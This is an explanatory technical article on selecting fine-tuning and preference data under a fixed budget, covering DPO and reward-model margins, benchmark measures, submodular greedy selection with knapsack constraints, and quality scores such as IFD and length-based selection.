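# Selecting fine-tuning data under a fixed budget, and how preference-data quality is measured

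## Fine-tuning data, preference pairs and how results are measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already been pretrained on a very large body of general text. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a model fresh from it tends to continue the text when a user wanted an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continuing with unrelated scraps of web text. Fine-tuning uses much less data, written or selected for a purpose, to train such a model to answer questions, handle tasks in a particular field or decline dangerous requests.

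People who fine-tune a model usually have more candidate examples than it makes sense to use. The full set of candidates is called the pool, and the budget is the limit on examples, tokens, computing operations or money. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a survey by Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), lists redundant examples, examples that do not fit the intended task and an uneven spread of difficulty among the problems with pools. Some answers are also wrong. Training on a near-copy takes as much computing time as training on something new, because the model still has to process the example and update its parameters. Human labels also cost money. Lambert puts data budgets for preference training on the order of $100,000 to $1 million, which open research groups could not afford.

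Researchers sometimes select data without calling it data selection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose recipe most later work adapted. OpenAI dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user.

### One prompt, first stage: supervised fine-tuning

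In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example consists of a prompt and one answer to it. In one of Lambert's sample prompts, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The answer might sympathize, suggest one practice run, and advise the user to pick one or two points for the audience to remember. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce that answer, token by token. For InstructGPT, hired contractors wrote such answers, and the SFT set had about 13,000 prompts.

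The loss is the number that training pushes down. In SFT it is the cross-entropy, an average over the T tokens of the answer:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

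The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters in small steps in the opposite direction to the gradient. An embedding is a much shorter list of numbers that represents a token or a whole text, so that related meanings are close together. Many scores for ranking training data are computed from gradients or embeddings.

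### The same prompt, second stage: a preference pair

Lambert compares the sympathetic reply with a blunter one, which says that the user will be fine and should run through the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. If a labeller reads both and marks the sympathetic reply as better, the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply form a preference pair. Unlike an SFT example, the pair also includes an example of what to avoid.

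The label can come from a person, another language model acting as judge, or an automatic scorer. The answers also come from different sources. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used answers from the team's own SFT models, which makes them close to on-policy data (answers generated by the model being trained). Many public datasets use answers from other models.

Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. Ranking K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the model they were training overfit in one pass. They then processed all the pairs from a prompt together. Because of the overlap, 36 pairs from one prompt are much less useful than 36 pairs from different prompts, and a budget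 counted in pairs can hide this.

Labellers do not always agree. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste, and some is label noise, where a label marks the worse answer as the better one. The two are hard to tell apart from the dataset alone.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number, the answer's score r. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

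P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the sympathetic reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a labeller picks the sympathetic reply. Adding ten to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

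Training minimises −log P over the pairs, which is 0.20 here. If the labeller had marked the blunt reply as better, the loss would have been 1.70 and the resulting adjustment more than four times as strong. So when the reward model already ranks a pair with confidence, a wrong label changes the model more than a right one does.

The formula assumes that a single scale of quality underlies all the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, describes two ways people depart from this assumption. Their preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ from one another in ways that no number of pairwise labels can fully identify.

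### Direct preference optimisation and the two margins

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to a reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began.

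Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model can go. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to answer y on prompt x. The model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

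r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the term cancels. With the model in training, π, in place of the ideal one, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)) )

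This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the reward is computed from the language model's own probabilities. The difference inside the outer brackets is the implicit reward margin. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the sympathetic reply by 4 and lowers that of the blunt one by 6, the margin becomes 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.31.

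DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), which was 0.5 at the start and is 0.27 now, so it gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The margin can widen even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster.

The explicit reward margin is the difference between the scores a separate reward model gives the two responses, r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected), or 1.5 in the earlier example. It stays fixed once someone has picked the reward model, whereas the implicit margin depends on the language model, the reference, β and the point in training. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the two margins correlate only weakly. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins across the whole range, including some that were strongly negative. By contrast, implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter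 Llama model matched each other well.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a conflict. A reward model had labelled an incorrect answer as chosen, with an explicit margin of 6.2. The language model's implicit margin on the same pair was −5.5, which favours the correct answer. Many studies that select pairs by margin, including this one, use absolute values, so a strong disagreement with the label (−5.5) is treated the same as an equally strong agreement (5.5).

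### What a study can report

Loss on held-out answers is the easiest outcome to compute, but it can be misleading. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit on this measure after one pass through the data. They still trained for sixteen passes because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

Reward models are usually measured by accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of unseen pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on pairs judged by labellers whose judgements were used in training and 69.6% on pairs judged by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the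 labels in four public datasets. Reward models trained on this data kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. Held-out pairs from the same dataset also share its prompts and labelling habits, including mistakes.

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models, a collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that it contains 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The same paper found that among the best reward models at the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

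Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on these. One of its six parts, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers to check that a reward model does not favour some of them over others. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both benchmarks but leaves out Ties because it does not suit a judge that must pick one best answer.

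A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts results much better in best-of-N sampling than in PPO training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with sixteen answers to each prompt, and the reward models' scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers. In PPO, reward models that were well matched to the language model being trained produced about equally good results with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Some top-scoring reward models helped little because they descended from a different base model than the language model did.

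Win rate measures the trained language model itself. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and reported that DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. They then compared the two methods directly. GPT-4 favoured DPO in 47% of cases when asked only which summary was better, and in 54% when also asked to consider which was more concise. People favoured DPO in 58%. The first prompt would have given the wrong winner because GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. On individual comparisons, though, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another.

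A win rate also doesn't measure how large the improvement was or whether the preferred answer was true. Lambert warns that a few thousand SFT examples can raise a model's scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but that the gain does not always carry over to harder skills. Chat win rates alone are therefore weak evidence that a small subset does as well as the whole pool.

General benchmarks, with fixed questions in mathematics, reading or programming, fill some of that gap. They also reveal capability loss, the fall in general scores after preference training. Ouyang and colleagues saw this in reading comprehension and translation from French, called it an "alignment tax", and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining objective back in. These benchmarks don't test most of what people ask for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests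 from OpenAI's customers at the time, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Safety tests are the least settled of these measures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These tests measure harm only indirectly. The team first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. The team also had labellers prioritize helpfulness when comparing answers for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models.

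## Choosing a subset under a fixed budget as an optimisation problem

Each of these measures, from held-out loss to win rate, gives a number for a trained model. Selecting data means looking for the examples that lead to the best number within the budget. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, state the problem for a limit on the number of examples:

maximise f(S) over all subsets S of D with |S| ≤ K

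Here D is the pool, |S| is the number of examples in S, and f(S) is the test performance of the model after training on S. Yin and Rush then consider a version in which K limits computing operations, including those used to score the pool.

The function f has no formula, and Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, point out that finding f(S) for even one subset takes a training run. There is also no gradient to follow from one subset to a better one, because an example is either in or out. The number of possible subsets is also too large to search. There are about 3,700 digits in the number of ways to choose 1,350 examples from 270,000, a realistic size for a fine-tuning pool. Jha and colleagues shrink the problem by grouping similar examples into clusters and choosing whole clusters, but there are still 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 clusters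 out of 100, and trying them all at one minute per training run would take 143 years. They instead train an agent to add clusters one after another.

### Additive and submodular objectives

Practical methods replace f with a function that is cheaper to compute, and the right search procedure depends on how that function behaves as the set grows. The marginal gain of an example v is what it adds to a set S:

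f(v | S) = f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S)

A function is monotone if no marginal gain is negative, so adding data never lowers the set's value. It is additive if an example's gain does not depend on what else is in the set, so the set's value is the sum of its members' individual scores. It is submodular if an example's gain never increases as the set grows, which economists call diminishing returns. Formally, f(v | S) ≥ f(v | T) whenever T contains S and v is not in T.

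Suppose f counts the different skills a subset teaches. Example A teaches skills 1, 2, 3 and 4, B teaches 1, 2 and 3, and C teaches 5 and 6. B adds three skills on its own but none after A. C adds two in either case. This function is monotone and submodular but not additive.

Many selection methods give every example a score and take the K highest. Suppose K = 2 and an example's score is the number of skills it covers. If A scores 4, B scores 3 and C scores 2, these methods take A and B, which together cover only four skills because A already covers all of B's. A and C would have covered six.

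If f is additive, ranking examples by score and taking the highest finds the best subset. If a set leaves out an example that scores higher than one of its members, swapping the two raises the total. This argument requires each example's score to stay the same whatever else is in the set. Otherwise, ranking is not guaranteed to work in general, although it still does if f is an increasing function of an additive total, such as its square root.

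When the pool is repetitive, selecting the highest-scoring examples can cover far fewer skills than the budget allows. If a pool has ten near-copies of an example A, which teaches four skills, and nine examples that each teach three skills of their own, then with K = 10 the ten highest-scoring examples are all copies of A and cover only four skills. One copy and the nine other examples would cover 31.

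### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

The greedy algorithm starts from an empty set. At each step it computes the marginal gain of every remaining example and adds the one with the largest gain, until it has K examples. In the first example above, it takes A (gain 4) and then recomputes. B now has a gain of 0 and C a gain of 2, so it takes C and covers all six skills.

Some papers also use "greedy" for plain ranking. Yin and Rush describe a "two-step greedy algorithm" that scores every example once and then takes the highest scores up to the budget. They justify it by assuming that f is monotone and submodular, but the classical guarantee for such functions applies only to the procedure that recomputes the gains after each choice.

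Even that procedure can miss the best set. If E, which teaches skills 1, 2 and 5, and F, which teaches 3, 4 and 6, replace B and C, the algorithm still takes A first and finishes with five skills, while E and F together teach six. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if f is monotone and submodular and an empty set has value zero, the greedy set reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K of the best possible value. This bound is 75% for K = 2 and 65% for K = 10, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

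To prove this, suppose that after some number of steps the greedy set falls short of the best value by a gap g. Adding all K examples of the best set would close the gap, because f is monotone. Because f is submodular, those K examples together add no more than the sum of their individual marginal gains, so at least one of them has a marginal gain of g/K or more. The next greedy step gains at least as much, so it removes at least 1/K of the gap. After K steps, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. According to *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), no polynomial-time method that can only query the values of sets achieves a better ratio in general.

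For 5 clusters out of 100, the greedy algorithm needs 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 evaluations instead of 75 million. That is feasible even if each evaluation is a small training run. For 1,350 examples out of 270,000, it needs about 360 million evaluations, so f has to be almost instant to compute.

The 63% guarantee describes the worst case. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper version based on the curvature c, which is the largest share of its stand-alone value that any example loses when the rest of the pool is already in the set. The guarantee becomes (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is 79% for c = 0.5 and approaches 100% as c falls to zero and the function becomes additive. But if f counts skills, one exact duplicate in the pool makes c equal to 1 and brings the guarantee back to 63%.

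For f, Chang and colleagues use the log-determinant of a matrix built from the gradients of the selected examples. This function, which they prove is submodular, grows most when a new example has a large gradient in a direction the set does not yet cover. However, they report that greedy selection with it often does much worse in practice than the bound suggests. They measured marginal gains falling to half of the first step's value within 10 to 30 steps. The theorem still holds because it concerns the log-determinant, not the trained model's performance.

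Chang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain from each added example to conflicts between gradients. Their method subtracts a penalty from an example's gain if its gradient points against the average gradient of the examples already chosen. Models trained on the 10% of the data it selected matched or beat models trained on the full pool across eight benchmarks. The explanation is less convincing than this result, because their bound on how fast gains shrink depends on squared inner products between gradients. These are as large for near-copies as for opposed gradients, but the penalty applies only to opposed ones.

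### Ranking and greedy selection on the same data

Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, compared the two procedures directly. They chose about 1,350 examples, or 0.5%, from a pool of 270,000, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Their function adds up each selected example's relevance to a small target set and subtracts a penalty for every pair of selected examples with similar gradients:

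f(S) = Σ relevance(x) − λ Σ similarity(x, x′)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Taking the most relevant examples scored 45.9, and greedy selection with the penalty scored 47.4. Random subsets averaged 45.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3 over three runs, so the 0.9-point advantage of taking the most relevant examples may be due to chance. Training on the full pool scored 51.6.

Redundancy should do more harm when the budget is small, because each wasted place is a larger share of the total. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues' full method, which also adds as many as ten synthetic examples, outperformed a ranking method by 0.9 points when both could use 5% of the pool and by 2.7 points at 0.5%. A mild penalty worked best. With a very large λ, the algorithm sacrificed relevance for diversity and chose uninformative examples.

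The penalty also removes the 63% guarantee because f is no longer monotone; adding a near-copy can now lower it. Some randomised algorithms have guarantees for such functions, but Zhao and colleagues used the ordinary greedy procedure and claim no guarantee for it.

They also tried facility location, a standard monotone submodular function that does come with the guarantee. It adds up the similarity between each target example and its closest match in the selected set. It did worse than ranking. After about ten selections, every target example had a close match, so the remaining gains were near zero and the rest of the choices were effectively random. The guarantee of a near-optimal value of f was therefore little help in choosing the remaining examples.

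### Token budgets

If the budget limits the number of examples, a one-line answer and a four-page answer count the same. If the budget is in tokens, each example v uses c(v) tokens, and the total for the chosen examples must not exceed the budget B. This is a knapsack constraint, named after the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity.

The obvious change to the greedy algorithm is to divide each example's marginal gain by its length in tokens and take the example with the highest ratio. Suppose the budget is 10 tokens, one example has value 2 and length 1, and another has value 10 and length 10. The algorithm takes the short example, because its value per token is 2 and the long one's is 1. The long example then no longer fits, so the algorithm ends with a value of 2 when it could have had 10. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular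 Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a scaled version of this case in which the result can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best.

The standard fix is to compare the greedy set with the most valuable single example that fits the budget, and keep the better of the two. In this case that recovers the 10. Researchers took decades to work out the method's exact worst-case guarantee. Wolsey's early analysis guaranteed about 36% of the best value. Many later papers cited 39%, but the proof had a gap, which Tang and colleagues closed while raising the guarantee to 40.5%. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) puts the exact figure at about 42.9%, using a proof that relies partly on computer checks.

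Better guarantees require more computation. Baliga and colleagues cite a variant that tries adding the best single item to every intermediate greedy set, which guarantees 50%. Running the greedy algorithm from every possible small starting set restores the full 63%, but Tang and colleagues estimate that the original version needs on the order of n⁵ evaluations for a pool of n items, or around 10²⁷ for a pool of 270,000.

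The guarantee also depends on what the program does when the example with the most gain per token does not fit in the remaining budget. The program should skip it and continue with the others. Baliga and colleagues show that stopping at that example lowers the worst-case guarantee from 42.9% to 35.8%.

In ordinary fine-tuning the repair will rarely matter, because single examples are tiny compared with the budget. Baliga and colleagues note that if no item uses more than a fraction δ of the budget, greedy selection by gain per token alone guarantees 1 − e^(−(1−δ)). With a budget of a million tokens and no example longer than 4,000, δ is 0.004 and the guarantee is 63.1%, almost the same as for examples of equal length. The repair is more useful when the items are whole clusters or datasets, because a single one could take up half the budget.

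### How the usual assumptions fail

Yin and Rush observe that selection methods commonly rely on two unstated assumptions: that the trained model's performance is monotone and submodular in the data, and that the target set comes from the same distribution as the final test. Yin and Rush adopt both without testing them.

More data can make a model worse, so performance isn't always monotone in the amount of data. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four datasets, using either all the data or 5% of it. On MetaHate, a hate-speech dataset, their best 5% subset gave an accuracy of 94.0%, against 83.2% for the full data. They attribute this to the selection filtering out noisy examples. On a dataset of app reviews, the subset was better by only 0.3 points, which is too little to count as evidence, and on the other two datasets the full data was better by about 4 and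 7 points. The MetaHate figure is also the best result from seven learned selection methods, the worst of which reached 50.5%. A better small subset existed, but someone using a single method could easily have missed it.

If extra examples can do harm, it makes sense to treat K as a maximum and stop early. Chang and colleagues include a rule that stops selection once the marginal gain falls below a set fraction of the first gain.

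Submodularity fails when examples are useful only in combination. A factory might fine-tune a model for its maintenance staff, using one example to teach that the code "grade 4" in the logs means a coolant leak, and another to teach that a coolant leak requires shutting down the pump. The test question is what to do about a grade 4 fault. Either example alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 10. The gain from the second example therefore rises from 0 to 10 once the first is in the set, whereas under a submodular function an example's gain never rises as the set grows. If the pool also contains two unrelated examples worth 1 each and K is 2, the greedy algorithm picks those two and ends with a value of 2 instead of 10.

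*Add-One-In* (2025) has a language model pick the next example at each greedy step. It relies on a weaker guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ), where γ measures how close the objective is to submodular. At γ = 0.5, the guarantee is 39%. For the two maintenance examples, γ is zero, so the guarantee is also zero.

It is hard to say how common such combinations are in real pools, because testing for them directly would take very many training runs. Zhao and colleagues' results for random subsets allow a rough check. If f is submodular, the average score of random subsets must rise more and more slowly as the subsets grow. The MMLU scores were 45.0 with 0.5% of the pool, 45.9 with 1%, 46.5 with 5% and 51.6 with all of it. The gain per added percentage point of data was 1.8, then 0.15, then 0.05. This is consistent with diminishing returns, though the differences between the small subsets are within the noise,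 and an average over random subsets could hide many pairs like the one above.

The assumption about the target set is easy to satisfy in a benchmark study. Zhao and colleagues took their target examples from the same benchmarks they tested on. Jha and colleagues randomly split off the test sets for MetaHate and the app reviews from their existing data. Someone building a product has no such sample of future requests, and users' needs change after training. Most of the requests behind InstructGPT were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, so a target set of multiple-choice questions would have led to selecting the wrong examples.

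A target set from the right distribution can also be too small. Zhao and colleagues' target set was so small that facility location ran out of useful gains after ten examples. Schmidt and colleagues report that selecting by relevance works best under distribution shift, when the training data differ from what the model will face. The risk from a poor target set is also greatest then, because it may be the only information about the test, and an unrepresentative one misdirects the whole selection. They also conclude that the best subset depends on the task and the budget, so a subset that worked for one project may not suit another.

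### Coresets, data mixing and active learning

Coreset selection is a closely related problem. Yin and Rush use "coreset" to mean a subset chosen so that a model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on the full dataset. In targeted selection, the goal can be to outperform training on the full dataset, since much of a general pool may be irrelevant to the task or even harmful. Usage varies, though, and Zhao and colleagues call their targeted subsets coresets too. Some methods build a small coreset for each training step instead of one for the whole run, which Schmidt and colleagues discuss as a way to fit training into limited memory.

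Data mixing sets the proportion of training data that comes from each source, without judging individual documents. A mixture might be 50% web pages, 30% code and 20% textbooks. The search is much smaller than in subset selection because the only unknowns are a handful of weights that add up to one. Jha and colleagues describe two methods developed for pretraining. DoReMi optimises the mixture, while CLIMB tries random mixtures and trains a predictor on the results to suggest better ones. Their own adaptation of CLIMB includes or excludes whole clusters, so it falls between mixing and subset selection.

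In active learning, the examples have no labels yet, and the budget pays for labelling them. The learner therefore cannot select examples using a score that depends on their labels, such as the gradient of the loss. But it can use each batch of new labels to choose which examples to label next.

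## Scores for quality, difficulty and diversity

Someone without a sample of the target task has to replace f with a score based on general ideas about good training examples. The answers should be right and well written, the tasks should challenge the model, and the chosen examples should differ from one another. Many more of these scores appeared in 2023 and 2024, after several papers reported that a small, well-chosen dataset could work as well as a large one.

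### The thousand examples of LIMA

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Zhou and colleagues took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers compared the model with five others on 300 test prompts. They preferred it to Alpaca 65B, the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples, and found its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. To explain these results, the paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

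The win over Alpaca is weak evidence about selection, because the two datasets come from different sources and neither is a subset of the other. The test conditions were also favorable, since colleagues of the people who wrote the training prompts wrote 230 of the test prompts, and the two groups had been in close contact.

Some smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model address the question more directly. ChatGPT graded the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers, and using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no further gain. But the filters also removed every answer shorter than 1,200 characters, so part of the difference may come from length.

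Later work narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The GSM8K model was much better at the mathematics, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers, although many were wrong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews studies that found that alignment mostly changes a small set of stylistic tokens, and argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. It seems that a thousand examples can teach a capable model to answer like an assistant, but that the model needs examples of a specific skill to learn that skill.

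### Grades from a language model

Zhou and colleagues admit that writing such examples by hand is hard to scale up. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of every answer in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5. They kept the examples that scored 4.5 or more, which left 9,229 of 52,002.

With GPT-4 as judge, models trained on this subset beat models trained on all of Alpaca on four test sets with 730 prompts in total. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and the model trained on the subset won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. The subset also beat a random subset of the same size, so the improvement did not come just from training on less data. A looser threshold of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and did about as well as the full dataset. When Chen and colleagues drew random samples from the 9,229 examples, 9,000 did better than 3,000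 or 6,000, which doesn't fit well with the plateau in the LIMA experiments.

On MMLU, however, the 7-billion-parameter model scored highest with the full dataset, at 40.9. It scored 38.8 with the graded subset and 36.9 with the random one, so selecting by grade recovered about half of the points lost by training on less data.

### Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

The perplexity of the pool's answer, given the prompt, is the most direct measure of difficulty. But an answer can be improbable simply because it contains rare words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, correct for this with the instruction-following difficulty score (IFD), which divides the answer's average loss with the prompt by its average loss without it:

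IFD = loss(answer | prompt) / loss(answer)

Suppose one prompt asks for a Welsh translation of "The library closes at noon" and another asks for a polite email declining an invitation. With invented losses, the scores might be:

| Example | Loss without prompt | Loss with prompt | Perplexity with prompt | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh translation | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| Polite email | 1.25 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.80 |

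The translation is harder by perplexity, but the email is harder by IFD. The stock phrases of a polite refusal are almost as predictable without the prompt as with it. A high IFD therefore means that the prompt does little to help the model predict the answer, which is not quite the same as the task being hard.

Li, Zhang and colleagues keep the examples with the highest scores below 1. A score above 1 means that the prompt makes the answer less likely, which they take as a sign that the prompt and answer do not match. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, define IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead of losses. The same examples score above 1 in both versions, but the two can rank examples differently. If the prompt lowers one answer's loss from 2.0 to 1.0 and another's from 4.5 to 3.0, the second answer has the higher ratio of losses (0.67 against 0.50) but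 the lower ratio of perplexities (0.22 against 0.37).

To test the score, Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B for one pass on 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow instructions, then used it to score the pool. Three people compared models trained on the top-scoring subsets with models trained on the full datasets, using 100 prompts. The model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca won 49 comparisons, lost 26 and tied 25. The model trained on the top 10% of WizardLM, whose 70,000 prompts are more complex, won 37 and lost 31, a difference too small to show which model is better. On both datasets, the subset models scored about five points lower on MMLU. Examples with low IFD made worse training data than random ones, so the score is informative.

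The cut-off at 1 filters out answers that don't fit the prompt, but it can miss relevant answers that are incorrect. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the pool's ten-token answer gives 418 instead of 408. Without the prompt, the average loss is 2.0 for either answer. With the prompt, each token of the correct answer might have a loss of 0.4, for an IFD of 0.20. In the wrong answer, nine tokens have the same loss, but the wrong digit has a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 6.9. This raises the average to 1.05 and the IFD to 0.53, which is still well below 1 but more than double the correct answer's score. A method that selects the highest scores will therefore favour the wrong answer.

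Perplexity has the same weakness. A grader that can do the sum would catch the mistake, so it makes sense to check correctness before ranking by difficulty.

### The longest answers

A program can also simply select the longest answers, regardless of their content. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can be a strong baseline and cites a 2024 paper on it, *Long Is More for Alignment*. It works possibly because long answers tend to contain more detail and more worked steps. But when the budget counts examples, choosing 600-token answers over 60-token ones also provides ten times as much training text. Judges also often favor long answers, as GPT-4 did with the DPO summaries.

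If the grader and the final judge both prefer long answers, the evaluation can hide the grader's bias. Suppose the pool has two correct answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" One is "100 °C", and the other adds three paragraphs on pressure and altitude. The grader gives the short answer 4 and the long one 5. A threshold of 4.5 then removes all the short answers of this kind, and the model learns to write at length. The judge prefers the model's long answers, so the grader appears to have chosen well. AlpaGasus took both its grader and its main judge from OpenAI, so its human study is important evidence, though people can favour length too.

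An experiment by Cui and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much length alone can affect scores. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on random sets of 50,000 examples. After training on an ordinary random set, the model scored 34.7 on chat tests judged by a language model and 76.4 on benchmarks with fixed answers. With random sets whose quotas favoured longer conversations, it averaged 38.2 and 75.1. The chat score rose by 3.5 points without any attempt to select better examples. The scores for the ordinary set come from a single run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

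AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test, also reports a win rate corrected for length. In Han and Huang's experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, training on the 10% of WizardLM with the highest IFD gave a slightly higher raw win rate than training on the full dataset, 6.3% against 6.0%, but a lower corrected win rate, 12.8% against 14.8%. On Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, the IFD subset stayed ahead after the correction. Some of these gains are therefore real and others depend on length, and raw win rates alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

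### Tags, clusters and distance

Scoring each example separately cannot reveal near-copies. InsTag (2023) uses a language model to write free-form tags describing the request in each prompt, and a selector can then look for examples with tags missing from the chosen set. Tagging is slow because the language model has to process the whole pool. Cui and colleagues needed more than 28 hours on one graphics processor to tag 939,000 examples.

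Clustering takes less compute. It groups examples with similar embeddings and selects some from each group. By itself this seems to achieve little. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on samples spread across clusters did about as well as models trained on random samples. Sampling across clusters doesn't remove bad answers, and a garbled example can look valuable because it resembles nothing else.

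DEITA, a method from 2024, combines diversity with scores for the complexity of the prompt and the quality of the answer. Han and Huang describe the two scoring models, which imitate the ratings of proprietary language models. A program then works down the combined ranking and skips any example whose embedding is too close to one it has already selected.

The results of a distance rule depend heavily on the ranking order. The two versions of the multiplication example, with 408 and 418, have almost identical embeddings, so the rule keeps whichever is ranked first. Ranking by IFD puts the version with the wrong answer first, and the rule then discards the correct version as a duplicate.

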